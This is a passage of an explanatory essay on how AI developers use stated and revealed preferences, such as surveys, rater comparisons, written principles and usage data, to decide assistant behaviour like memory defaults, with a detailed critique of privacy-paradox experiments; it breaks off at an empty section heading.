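# Stated Attitudes and Actual Behaviour in Finding Out What People Want from AI

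## Stated and revealed preferences in AI development

Companies that build AI systems have to decide how those systems behave, including how long an answer runs, which requests to refuse and what to remember about a user. Many of them first try to find out what people want, using broadly two kinds of evidence. One is stated preferences, the economists' term for what people say they want in a survey, an interview, a written instruction or a discussion. The other is revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people choose. The two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) traces the distinction to economics, marketing and the social sciences, where researchers have long known about this mismatch. One much-studied example is the privacy paradox, in which people reportedly say they are concerned about privacy but readily disclose personal data.

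### Use is up and opinion is down

Something similar seems to be happening with AI as a whole. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 US adults by telephone in March 2026. Of these, 51% said they had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% in April 2025, and the share who had used them to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44% to 55%. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at the university, called the contradiction between use and trust "striking".

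In the poll, 27% volunteered that they had never used AI tools and 4% gave no answer, so about 69% had used them for something. Since 55% expect more harm than good from AI, at least 24% of adults must be in both groups. This overlap needs some explanation other than that the users and the pessimists are different people, but the figures do not support the conclusion that people don't mean what they tell pollsters.

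Part of the explanation is that "have used" includes people who tried a chatbot once, found it useless and now expect the worst, so they count towards both numbers. I would guess a bigger part is that people can find a thing handy and still worry about it, as most readers probably know from their own lives.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 30% said chatbots help their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it, while 71% expected the spread of AI to make their personal information less secure. Both results are consistent with respondents answering honestly.

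Heavy users of AI have a better opinion of it in general than non-users do, but they worry about data just as much. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the United States to be positive and 29% expected it to be negative, while 9% of non-users expected a positive impact and 54% a negative one. For personal privacy and data security, 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected a negative impact.

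Some people also have little choice about using AI. In Rutgers' summer 2026 survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI, and 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. The survey used an opt-in online sample, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The finding that more Americans are negative than positive about AI is solid, though. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples and found this in all of them, despite differences in wording.

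Another problem with using the Quinnipiac figures to compare what people say with what they do is that the figures on AI use are also self-reported. The interviewers asked people whether they had used AI, and nobody checked their answers.

### The terms, applied to an assistant's memory

An AI assistant may be able to remember personal details from earlier conversations, such as the user's job, a child's name or a diagnosis. The developer has to decide whether this memory is on or off by default, when the user hasn't expressed a preference.

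An attitude is a general evaluation of something, favourable or unfavourable, as when a user says, "I don't like companies keeping notes on me." An intention is a plan to act, such as "I'm going to switch memory off tonight." "I would rather have memory off until I turn it on" is a stated preference, because it ranks the options that the developer is choosing between. People mix these up in conversation and in many questionnaires. But a user who dislikes the notes can still not prefer memory off by default, because she likes not having to repeat herself, and a user who does prefer it off by default may never plan to switch it off.

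Now suppose she leaves memory on for six months. A researcher observes only that she didn't change the setting. To call this a revealed preference for memory, the researcher has to assume that she knew the assistant was remembering things, knew she could stop it, could find the setting without much trouble, and had an acceptable alternative. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the same behaviour supports a different conclusion. A revealed preference is therefore always partly the researcher's interpretation, which is easy to forget when data from a server log look like plain fact.

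Elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people want, whether it relies on questions or on choices. When Quinnipiac asked about harm, it was asking people for a forecast, which is not a preference by these definitions. A developer could know how many people expect harm from AI and still not know where to set the memory switch.

### Four routes into a model

People's wishes reach an AI model by four main routes, which differ in what they record and in whose wishes they pick up.

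| Route | Words or choices | Who takes part | What it could capture about memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | Choices between texts, usually with nothing at stake for the rater | Mostly hired raters; sometimes another AI model | Whether raters prefer a reply that mentions an earlier detail |
| Written principles | Words | Mainly the developer's staff, with some public comment | A rule about when to bring up a remembered detail |
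| Surveys and interviews | Words | Whoever the researcher samples, including non-users | Whether people say memory should start off |
| Usage data | Mostly choices, with some written feedback | Users only, and frequent users most of all | How many users switch memory off |

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers commonly use many of these choices to train a reward model, which scores responses. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Developers then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. Newer methods skip the separate reward model but still learn from the same kind of choices.

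Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of raters, and those that did tended to have fewer than 100. A reader of most of these papers could not work out whose wishes the model had learned. The sample consists of much-cited papers from 2016 to 2024, so it describes the research literature better than current practice inside companies.

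It isn't obvious whether these comparisons measure stated or revealed preferences. Smart and colleagues connect the method to revealed preference theory, since it infers what people value from what they pick. But they also quote an influential 2022 OpenAI paper, which describes its procedure as aligning the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's own labellers and researchers. Both descriptions are partly right. The rater does make a choice, but on behalf of an imagined user, and she never has to live with the resulting assistant. For example, she may like a reply that recalls a child's name without agreeing to let a company store her own child's name.

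Another approach is to write down principles for the model to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution. Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model uses these principles to critique and revise its own responses. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, adds that Anthropic uses the document to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The public can contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and organised public-input projects.

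This route records stated preferences, mostly those of people who work for the developer. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as covering the model and not the whole product, and lists memory among the product features outside it. Someone who wants memory off by default would therefore be commenting on the wrong document if they commented on the Model Spec.

Surveys and interviews can reach people whom the other routes miss. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of US adults do not use chatbots, and a survey is the most direct way to hear from them. But people often answer surveys quickly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) draws on PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers across 75 countries, who described in their own words how an AI should behave. Their answers averaged 40 words, and the median respondent finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13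 minutes. The paper sensibly treats the results as "top of mind" preferences. Survey answers also do not train a model by themselves. Someone at the company has to turn "it should respect my privacy" into a rule, a rating guideline or a setting.

Usage data include which settings people change, which answers they ask the assistant to redo, and whether they come back. People are not asked anything, so they are not tempted to give answers that make them look good. But the data leave out everyone who stayed away, including those who did so because of the data collection, and over-represent the 24% of US adults who use chatbots daily. More use also does not always mean that people are getting what they want. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising responses for user benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site", which makes sense only if people sometimes spend time on a product without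 benefiting from it.

### When the sources disagree

The economic concept of hypothetical bias helps in judging any of these sources. It is the difference between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do choose or pay when the decision is real. A respondent who says she would pay $5 a month for an assistant that stores none of her data loses no money if she wouldn't actually pay it.

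A procedure is incentive-compatible if respondents do best by answering truthfully. For example, researchers could ask a respondent the most she would pay for the storage-free assistant, then draw a price at random and sell it to her at that price only if it is no higher than the amount she named. If she named too much, she might have to pay more than the assistant is worth to her, and if she named too little, she might miss a price she would have accepted.

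Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, attached real money to both choices and written instructions. Their 267 US participants chose between pairs of lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar lotteries. Bonuses could depend on the agent's decisions, so careless instructions could cost the writer money. An agent given only a person's past choices correctly predicted 74% of their later choices, compared with 71% for an agent given only the written instructions. Two past choices were enough for an agent to predict as accurately as it did from the instructions.

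This is decent evidence that people find it hard to put their wishes into words even when they have a reason to try. Instructions that an AI wrote after facing the same task did about as well as the choice data, so the wishes could be put into words, though participants struggled to do so. But the gap is three percentage points, and about a quarter of participants communicated better through instructions. The test also somewhat favours choices, because it used more choices of the same kind as the yardstick. It doesn't show which agent people would endorse after thinking about it, and choosing between lotteries is very different from deciding whether an AI should remember a diagnosis.

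Disagreement can also come from how researchers measure preferences. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that people ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting AI help with writing, although urgency had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task required was the strongest predictor, with a correlation of about 0.6. The ranking makes people's error look larger than it was, because the average ranks were nearly equal, at 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. People recognised that effort mattered, but wrongly thought that urgency did too.

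In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said mattered in AI responses with how the same people rated actual responses. Whether the two matched depended on how the researchers measured qualities such as factuality. People's stated priorities did not predict their ratings when the researchers used features computed from the text, but did align with them when the researchers used other participants' impressions of each model. A company that had run only the text analysis might have concluded that its users did not know what they wanted.

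Suppose the developer of an AI assistant finds that 70% of survey respondents want memory off by default, but 90% of users leave it on. Perhaps the users never noticed the setting, in which case the usage log is weak evidence of what they want, and the developer should start by telling them about it. Perhaps they noticed and decided that the convenience was worth it, which is a reason to leave memory on, at least for them. The survey may also have reached many people who avoid the product because of its memory and so don't appear in the log. Or respondents may have pictured a company selling their medical history, while users were thinking of a saved recipe. These explanations all fit the two percentages but call for different products, so the developer would need to find out which of them apply before drawing a conclusion.

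## What the privacy experiments measured

People use "privacy paradox" for two different claims. The first is that people disclose more than you would expect from what they say. The second is that people who say they care a lot about privacy disclose as much as people who say they don't. The imagined mismatch over an assistant's memory, which 70% of respondents wanted off and 90% of users left on, fits the first claim. It doesn't show whether the 10% who switch memory off are mostly people who said they wanted it off. If they are, the survey found a real difference between users, even though it badly overstated how many would switch memory off.

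The well-known experiments give far stronger support to the claim about how much people disclose than to the claim about who discloses. In several of them, the researchers' tables show a fairly clear link between what people said and what they did.

### Disclosure to a shopping assistant and to market researchers

An early experiment, reported in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001), used something like an AI assistant. Volunteers at Humboldt University in Berlin, nearly all of them students, filled in a questionnaire about privacy and then shopped online for a camera or a winter jacket. In the shop, an animated assistant called Luci offered to ask them up to 56 multiple-choice questions and rank the products based on their answers. Buyers paid with their own money but had a one-in-ten chance of a 60% discount, which gave them a reason to want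 good recommendations.

The researchers deliberately included questions that a shop has little legitimate reason to ask, such as how photogenic the shopper was. Participants also signed a statement that their data would go to an unnamed company or, in a harsher version, to an anonymous entity with unknown plans for it. Every question had a "no answer" button.

The researchers used the questionnaires to sort 171 participants into four groups. The most worried, whom they called privacy fundamentalists, answered 86% of Luci's questions, only about ten percentage points fewer than the least worried. A separate panel had rated 32% of the camera questions and 39% of the jacket questions as more or less illegitimate. Even if the fundamentalists had refused only questions rated illegitimate, they would still have answered more than half of those.

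Luci's introductory page also had a field for the shopper's home address. The page gave no reason for wanting it, and a button let people carry on without filling it in. Adding up the results for the two privacy statements gives this picture:

| Group, by questionnaire | Participants | Gave a home address |
|---|---|---|
| Marginally concerned | 42 | 27 (64%) |
| Worried mainly about profiling | 45 | 16 (36%) |
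| Worried mainly about revealing identity | 34 | 8 (24%) |
| Privacy fundamentalists | 50 | 13 (26%) |

The least concerned were about two and a half times as likely as the fundamentalists to give an address, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The lowest rate was among people who had said that revealing their identity was what worried them. Spiekermann and colleagues emphasise the quarter of fundamentalists who gave their address without getting anything in return, which is indeed odd. But the questionnaire answers would still have helped predict who gave an address.

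Norberg, Horne and Horne (2007), in *The Privacy Paradox*, compared what people said with what they did more directly. They asked people whether they would be willing to disclose specific personal information. Twelve weeks later, as *The Perfect Storm* (2018) recounts, market researchers requested the same information from the same people, who disclosed more than they had said they would. Norberg and her co-authors expected this. According to *Human Aspects and Perception of Privacy in Relation to Personalization* (2018), they hypothesised that perceived risk shapes what people intend to disclose, while trust in whoever is asking shapes what they do disclose. The results gave little support to the part about trust, because the gap between intended and actual disclosure was about the same for a more trustworthy recipient as for a less trustworthy one.

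An advantage of this design is that the questions about disclosure and the later requests concerned the same items. But the researchers measured intentions, not preferences. Someone who says she wouldn't tell a company her income is partly predicting her own behaviour, and if she later discloses it, that doesn't show she is happy for the company to have it.

### Two shops and a one-euro discount

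In *Unwillingness to pay for privacy* (2012), Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch gave 225 students in Berlin the chance to buy one DVD, with a €7 subsidy, from either of two supposed branches of the same retailer. Both branches required a name, a postal address and an email address. The more intrusive "Frankfurt" branch also required date of birth and monthly income, while the "Cologne" branch required year of birth and favourite colour instead. When Frankfurt was €1 cheaper, 39 of 42 buyers chose it. When prices were equal, 15 chose Frankfurt and 17 chose Cologne.

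Most buyers in the discount experiment would not pay €1 to keep their income and exact birthday from a shop that already had their name and home address. The experiment could not measure what they would have paid to withhold their name and address, because neither branch let them do so. Buyers could also have made up an income. Beresford and colleagues report that all but one gave a plausible figure, but a made-up figure would probably be plausible too.

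The equal-price result has puzzled people more, because Cologne offered extra privacy for free and 75% of participants said they had a very strong interest in data protection. But the result comes from only 32 purchases, so a 95% confidence interval for Cologne's share is wide, from about 36% to 70%. A solid majority of such students might therefore prefer the less intrusive shop.

The questionnaire answers also fit the choices better than the paper suggests. Of the 32 buyers, 25 said they were less willing to give their income than their favourite colour, and 17 of those 25 bought from Cologne. The remaining seven buyers all chose Frankfurt. Beresford and colleagues consider whether stated dissatisfaction is uninformative because it is "uncorrelated with choices", but on this question answers and choices were clearly correlated. The students answered after buying, so some may have adjusted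 their answers to fit their choice. Even so, the puzzling behaviour is limited to eight people who minded giving their income and gave it anyway for no discount.

A later Berlin experiment did find a preference for privacy. Threatpost (2012) reported that 443 participants shopped for cinema tickets from two sellers, one of which also asked for a mobile number or permission to send marketing emails. The less intrusive seller took between 62% and 83% of the market when prices were equal, according to the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. When the intrusive seller was 50 cents cheaper, most people bought from it, although a fair number paid extra for privacy. It seems that people will usually take privacy when it's free and that many won't pay even small amounts for it.

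### The price depends on the starting point

The value people put on privacy depends heavily on whether they are paying to protect it or being paid to give it up, so the experiments don't show that privacy is worth less than 50 cents to most people.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give to get something, and willingness to accept is the least she would take to give it up. Suppose u(w, high) is how well off she is with wealth w and a lot of privacy, and u(w, low) is how well off she is with the same wealth and little privacy. Her willingness to accept is the amount A that makes u(w + A, low) equal to u(w, high). Her willingness to pay is the amount P that makes u(w − P, high) equal to u(w, low). A and P can differ because she starts out better off when she is giving up privacy than when she is buying it, but in standard theory the difference should be trivial when the sums are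 small.

In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested whether people's choice between money and privacy depends on which they are given first. They recruited 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh for a short survey and rewarded them with a gift card. The options were a $10 card that kept purchases anonymous and a $12 card that let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Some women received the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 one, while others received the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one. Both groups had the same two options, so the card they started with should not have affected their choice.

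Which card the women started with mattered a great deal. Of those who started with the anonymous card, 52.1% kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the identified card swapped it for the anonymous one. Swapping took no effort because the cards lay within arm's reach. Two other groups chose between the cards without starting with either. When the anonymous card was described first, 42.2% chose it, compared with 26.7% when it was described second, though this difference was only borderline significant. Nearly everyone in a control group picked a $12 anonymous card over a $10 identified one, so the women evidently understood the offer and liked anonymity.

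To express the main result as a ratio, Acquisti and colleagues assumed that anonymity was worth $2 to each woman who took the anonymous card and nothing to the rest. On that assumption, the average value was $1.04 for those who started with anonymity and $0.19 for those who didn't, so willingness to accept was 5.47 times willingness to pay. They compared this with an average ratio of 2.92 for ordinary private goods, from a 2002 review by Horowitz and McConnell.

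The assumed $2 cancels out, so the ratio is 52.1% divided by 9.7%, or about 5.4 before rounding. The 9.7% represents only six of 62 women, so the ratio is imprecise. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4 to 12, which includes 2.92. The data strongly support an effect of the starting point, but they don't establish that the effect is stronger for privacy than for a coffee mug.

The gift card experiment did not compare people's choices with anything they had said earlier about privacy, though it is often cited as evidence about the privacy paradox. Its survey covered attitudes to spending money. The experiment does undermine the use of behaviour as a standard for judging what people say, because the same choice gave 52% in one version and 10% in another, and it's unclear which figure people's words should match. Most earlier estimates of the monetary value of privacy used only one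 measure, usually how much people would accept to give it up. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007), in *When 25 Cents is too much*, also measured how much people would pay to protect it.

The same problem would arise with an assistant's memory. Suppose using memory brings a small benefit. A developer could count how many users give up the benefit to turn memory off when it is on by default, or how many refuse the benefit to keep memory off when it is off by default. The two counts could be very different, even for the same users and the same benefit.

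### Free Bitcoin at MIT

The largest of these experiments grew out of a student project to promote the use of Bitcoin, a digital currency, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In autumn 2014 a club offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 of the 4,494 students signed up for a digital wallet, the software that manages the coins. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) used the sign-up process to compare what students said about privacy with what they then did.

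Students stated their attitudes by rating from 1 to 5 how much it mattered whether their peers, the wallet provider and the government could track their transactions. The researchers classed 38% of them as having a high taste for privacy from peers, 55% from the provider and 42% from the government. The sign-up pages then randomly varied whether students were offered pizza, the order in which the wallets appeared, and whether students saw an extra text about encryption.

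#### The pizza

Every student saw a request to list five friends whose Bitcoin addresses they would like to know. A random half then saw a one-question survey that promised a free pizza and asked for three friends to share it with. Students identified their friends by MIT email address, and the researchers checked these against the university's directory. About 5% of the 1,543 students who saw both requests gave only invalid email addresses in the first, and 2.5% did so when offered pizza. Athey and colleagues call this a 54% decrease in the probability of protecting friends' privacy, and conclude that people give up private data quite easily for a small incentive.

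The other 95% of students had given at least one valid address before anyone mentioned pizza, so pizza cannot be why they disclosed it. The number of students giving only invalid addresses fell by about 44 between the plain request and the pizza request.

It's also unclear whether the pizza was responsible for those 44. The researchers showed the pizza request to a random group of students, but then compared those same students' answers to two different questions. The pizza question always came later, asked for three names instead of five and had a different purpose. A student who doesn't care about her friends' Bitcoin addresses might type nonsense to get to the next page, but she has a good reason to name her friends correctly if she wants to eat pizza with them. A cleaner test would have asked everyone the same question and offered pizza to half of them.

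The stated measure is a poor match too. Students had rated the tracking of their own transactions, but the pizza request was about their friends. A student can object to the government tracking her spending and still see no harm in telling a student club whom she eats with. The friends' addresses were already in an online directory, so students mainly disclosed the friendships. Athey and colleagues cite a survey as evidence that people regard contacts as private, in which 60% said they would never feel comfortable sharing their contact list. But their 2018 slides on *The Digital Privacy Paradox* show that the survey's 493 respondents came from outside the experiment, and a whole contact list is much more than three or five names.

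Given all this, it isn't surprising that stated concern made no difference to the pizza result, which is the best-known part of the study and also the weakest. Among students who saw the offer, those with a high taste for privacy gave only invalid addresses about as often as the others, with differences of roughly one percentage point or less.

#### The wallets

The wallet choice is a much better test because the ratings and the behaviour were about the same thing. Students chose from four wallets. Bank-like wallets kept transactions off Bitcoin's public record but let the company, and potentially the government, see them. An open-source wallet called Electrum needed no intermediary company and was harder for the government to track, but it put every transaction on the public record under a pseudonym. A student who had rated avoiding government tracking as very important could act on that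 by choosing Electrum.

Only 9% chose Electrum, while 71% chose a bank-like wallet. More importantly, students' privacy ratings barely predicted their choice. When the wallet most private from a given audience was listed first, the share of students choosing it differed little between those with a high taste for privacy from that audience and the others. The differences were −0.7 percentage points for the public, −1.6 for the provider and +0.7 for the government. With about 3,000 students, these estimates are consistent with a difference of a few points but not a large one. This is the best evidence in any of these experiments that what people say and what they choose can be almost unrelated.

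Still, we should be careful about generalising from this result. Students who rated privacy as very important weren't ranking wallets, and they could still want an app that easily turns Bitcoin into dollars. Many also had little at stake, since someone who plans to sell the coins and forget about them has few transactions to hide. By February 2016, 39% had cashed out and only 13% were regularly active.

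The order of the list, which should have been irrelevant, had more influence than the ratings. Students chose a bank-like wallet 78% of the time when one was at the top and 65% of the time otherwise. They chose a wallet that hid transactions from the provider 29% of the time when one was at the top and 15% of the time otherwise. *Designing Consent*, a field experiment with website cookie banners, similarly found that placing cookie options behind extra clicks shifted users strongly towards whatever was easier to reach.

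Half of the MIT students also saw a table comparing the wallets' privacy, security and convenience. In Athey and colleagues' regressions, the table reduced the influence of position from about 18 percentage points to 8 for privacy from the public, although they are rather dismissive of its effect. The reduction was similar for privacy from the provider, but the table also made students much less likely to choose the wallets that offered such privacy. The influence of position did not shrink for privacy from the government.

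#### The encryption text

All students read about a program for encrypting messages, and half of them saw an extra passage saying that it keeps "prying eyes" away. The program protected only the message that told the organisers where to send the coins, not later transactions. Students who saw the extra passage nevertheless took slightly fewer steps to avoid surveillance afterwards, so the researchers suspected that it had reassured them.

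The evidence for this is thin. Without the passage, 2.3% of students used a service that mixes their coins with other people's to hide the trail. The passage lowered this by about one percentage point, a difference of roughly 20 students against a dozen. It also lowered the share who kept their wallet separate from their bank account by about three points, from 88%. Both results are significant only at the lenient 10% level, and a third, on withholding a phone number or home address, isn't significant even at that level. Athey and colleagues call the results "only suggestive". The same part of the study also provides some evidence that people do act on their concerns, since 55% of participants tried to use the encryption program, although only about half of those succeeded.

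MIS Quarterly published a revised version in June 2026, with Alex Moehring as an additional author. The new title, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (2026), emphasises how the options are laid out, where the evidence is strongest. The abstract still mentions small incentives, but MIT Sloan's summary gives the effects of the wallet order and the reassuring text as the two primary findings and doesn't mention the pizza incentive.

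### A weak link is different from no link

*Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions* (2025) reports an experiment in which people said how likely they would be to share a picture and later decided whether to share it. In 57 of the 223 cases where someone had called sharing "very unlikely", the person chose to share in both rounds of the game. The paper attributes such mismatches to the privacy paradox, but the table containing these results can also serve as evidence against it.

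The more willing people had said they were to share a picture, the more often they shared it. In the first round they shared 29% of the pictures they had called "very unlikely", 38% of the "unlikely" ones, 57% of the "unsure" ones, 62% of the "likely" ones and 67% of the "very likely" ones. These figures correspond to a correlation of about 0.27, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. People's statements therefore helped predict what they would share, although many individual statements were wrong.

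Even a correlation of 0.1 can matter. Suppose half of users are concerned about privacy and half disclose a particular fact. If concern and not disclosing have a correlation of 0.1, 45% of the concerned users disclose it, compared with 55% of the unconcerned. That difference is nearly useless for guessing what one person will do, but among a million users, 50,000 fewer people disclose in the concerned half than in the unconcerned half. If the correlation were zero, both halves would disclose at the same rate, and a developer could not use a survey of concern to predict who will disclose.

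Small studies can't distinguish between these situations. With 171 participants, as in the shopping-assistant experiment, a study has only about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant result when the true correlation is 0.1. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 780 participants. When a small study reports "no significant relationship" between concern and behaviour, readers need the confidence interval to judge whether the two could still be related.

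*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants in total. People with more concerns were less likely to use online services, less likely to share information and more likely to take protective measures. Concern did not predict whether people used social networks, the only one of these results that fits the strong form of the privacy paradox. The relationships were generally similar for what people intended and what they did, except for sharing information, which is the behaviour most of the debate is about. A newer synthesis, *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, draws on 305 empirical papers to sort out conflicting findings on the causes of concern and on seven of its consequences.

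These are mostly comparisons between people at one point in time, so they don't show that becoming more worried makes anyone share less. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of the Privacy Paradox* (2023), Dienlin, Masur and Trepte surveyed 1,403 people in Germany three times at six-month intervals. People who were more concerned than others shared slightly less. People also shared slightly less than usual when they were more concerned than usual, which is harder to explain by differences in personality or upbringing. But higher concern at one survey did not predict less sharing six months later, so it remains uncertain whether concern changes behaviour. The study also relied on people's own reports of how much they shared.

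Researchers sometimes use the term "privacy paradox" loosely. In *AI-Driven Public Services and the Privacy Paradox* (2022), Willems and colleagues described a mobile app for an AI-driven public service to 1,048 people and asked whether they would download it. The descriptions varied in how much personal information the app required. This made no difference to the answers, although people had general concerns about privacy, and the researchers concluded that their results confirmed the privacy paradox. But there was no app to download and nobody gave up any data, so the study only compared what people said about privacy in general with what they said about a hypothetical app. It may show that general concern doesn't carry over to people's judgement of a particular service, which would be useful to developers, but it can't show that people's behaviour differs from their stated attitudes.

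## Why words and behaviour differ

Someone can worry about privacy in general and still accept a particular app without contradicting herself, because these are answers to different questions. Researchers have proposed at least half a dozen other explanations for the gap between what people say and what they do, and several can be true of the same person. The right remedy depends on the explanation. A setting that users can lock might help those who leave an assistant's memory on because they gave in to convenience, but it won't help those who leave it on because they think the company will keep their data anyway.

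### Questions that don't match the choice

The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in the 1970s that an attitude predicts an act well only if the two are equally specific. The question should concern the same action, target, context and time as the behaviour. "How concerned are you about privacy?" matches none of these, so it is a poor predictor of whether someone will turn off an assistant's memory tonight before asking about a rash. It would be better to ask people how they feel about turning memory off before a question about their health. By the same reasoning, a general attitude should predict the total of many protective acts better than it predicts any one of them.

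Specific questions narrow the gap between words and behaviour but don't close it, so mismatched questions can't be the whole explanation. In the Berlin DVD experiment, students' choice of shop fitted fairly well with whether they minded giving their income more than their favourite colour. But *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?* (Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti, 2023) lists cases in which even specific attitudes were poor guides to behaviour. People's attitudes to the privacy of apps did not predict which apps they downloaded, and their expectations of privacy on social media did not match what they shared there. The MIT students' ratings were also specific, and they barely predicted the students' choice of wallet. A more specific question should therefore predict behaviour better, but the prediction will often still be poor.

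A related explanation is that people care less about whether they share information than about where it goes. Kirsten Martin and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of information, argue that a shared fact reduces someone's privacy "only if ceded or disclosed inappropriately". A patient who tells her doctor about her depression and would be horrified if her employer found out has a consistent preference, but she can't express it on a scale from "not at all concerned" to "very concerned".

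In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, the law professor Daniel Solove (2021) cites Zeynep Tufekci's study of social media profiles. Many participants revealed their romantic status and sexual orientation, which most people would call sensitive, but were more careful with phone numbers and addresses. Men's odds of listing a phone number were three times women's. This pattern makes sense if the main worry is unwanted attention from strangers, who can do more with a phone number.

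Someone can always find a difference in context after the event, so context is a testable explanation only if the researcher says in advance which difference should matter. For example, she might predict that people will let an assistant use its memory to plan meals but not to choose advertisements, and then check whether both their answers and their settings follow that pattern.

### What a small discount reveals

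Solove mainly argues against the view that behaviour shows how much people value privacy. James Cooper, another law professor, has argued that surveys show only that privacy has value, like most other things, and that policymakers should look at what people will trade it for. Solove responds by asking what we can conclude about how much a shopper values privacy if she tells an online bookshop the name of her favourite book in return for $1 off.

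In his view, her choice to reveal the book's title for a $1 discount shows very little. The title is one fact among thousands, so her choice doesn't show how much she values her personal data in general. It doesn't even show how much she values keeping the title private, since she would want far more than $1 if the book attacked her employer and the shop planned to tell her boss. It shows only that she thought the discount was worth the risk of telling this shop this fact.

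Suppose a shopper discloses information in return for a discount whenever the discount exceeds the probability of harm times the size of the harm. A $1 discount is enough if she thinks disclosure has a one-in-2,000 chance of doing her $1,000 of damage, since the expected harm is 50 cents. It is also enough if she is certain to suffer 50 cents' worth of annoyance. The purchase looks the same in both cases, so an observer can't tell from it whether she is risking $1,000 of damage or only 50 cents' worth of annoyance.

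Oddly, good privacy law should make personal data cheaper. If the law stops a shop from misusing information about a customer's income, she can safely reveal it for a small discount. Solove suggests this about the Berlin DVD shops, which had to follow European data protection rules. A low price might then be a sign that the protection works rather than that people don't want it.

Solove argues that general attitudes and specific choices are about different things, so they cannot conflict. This seems right as a criticism of people who infer the value of privacy from the discount someone accepts for giving it up, but it is less convincing as proof that the privacy paradox is a myth. If "I value my privacy highly" has no implications for any particular choice, a developer can't learn much from it. Colnago and colleagues point out that a gap still exists after it has been explained. They think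 much of the dispute is about the word "paradox", which can mean a real contradiction or only an apparent one.

The rival view is that people's stated attitudes are misleading. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, as when a respondent says that privacy matters a lot. Saying so may also make the respondent look sensible. The economist Caleb Fuller argues that people express more demand for privacy when they don't have to think about what they would give up for it.

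A survey about Gmail by Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, which Solove also describes, fits this view. Respondents rated automated scanning of their emails 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% said they would pay anything for a version without scanning, and the median among them was $15 a year. Nobody actually paid, so the gap is between an answer about intrusiveness and an answer about money. Cheap talk would produce this gap, but respondents could also find scanning quite intrusive and still not think avoiding it is worth $15, or think a company shouldn't charge for leaving their emails alone.

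To tell these apart, a researcher could randomly vary whether the question mentions a cost, and then actually charge some respondents. If people overstate what they want because their answers commit them to nothing, demand should fall when the question mentions a cost and fall again when they have to pay it. People who object to paying on principle should still choose the more private version when it is free.

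### Temptation and uncertainty

Someone may sincerely plan to protect her data and then share it to use a convenient service. The benefit is immediate, while any harm comes later. Economists use the term "present bias" for the tendency to give extra weight to immediate outcomes.

Suppose she values money she gets today in full and all later money at 60%. Offered $100 now or $150 in a year, she takes the $100, because the $150 feels like $90. Offered $100 in three months or $150 in fifteen months, she prefers the $150, because the two amounts feel like $60 and $90. But when the three months are up, she can have the $100 immediately, so she takes it instead of waiting for the $150 as she had planned.

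Uncertainty can produce the same first two choices in someone with perfect self-control. Suppose she values money the same whenever it arrives, but whoever owes her the money might go bankrupt first. She thinks the payer is equally likely to be completely safe or shaky, with a shaky payer having a 30% risk of failing in every three-month period. On average, $150 in a year is then worth about $93 to her, so she takes $100 now. When both payments are delayed by three months, the $100 is worth $85 and the $150 about $88, so she prefers to wait for the $150. If the payer is still in business three months later, she has more reason to think it is safe. The $150 is then worth about $103 to her, more than the $100 she could take immediately, so she keeps to her plan.

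Ignacio Cofone's *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) uses this kind of argument to defend people who value privacy but disclose their data anyway. They don't know what companies will do with the data or how likely harm is, so they may be responding sensibly to unknown risks. Cofone also suggests a way to tell whether uncertainty or temptation explains the disclosure. People who know they give in to temptation should pay to restrict their later choices, while people who are uncertain should pay to keep their options open until they know more.

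#### The coffee vouchers

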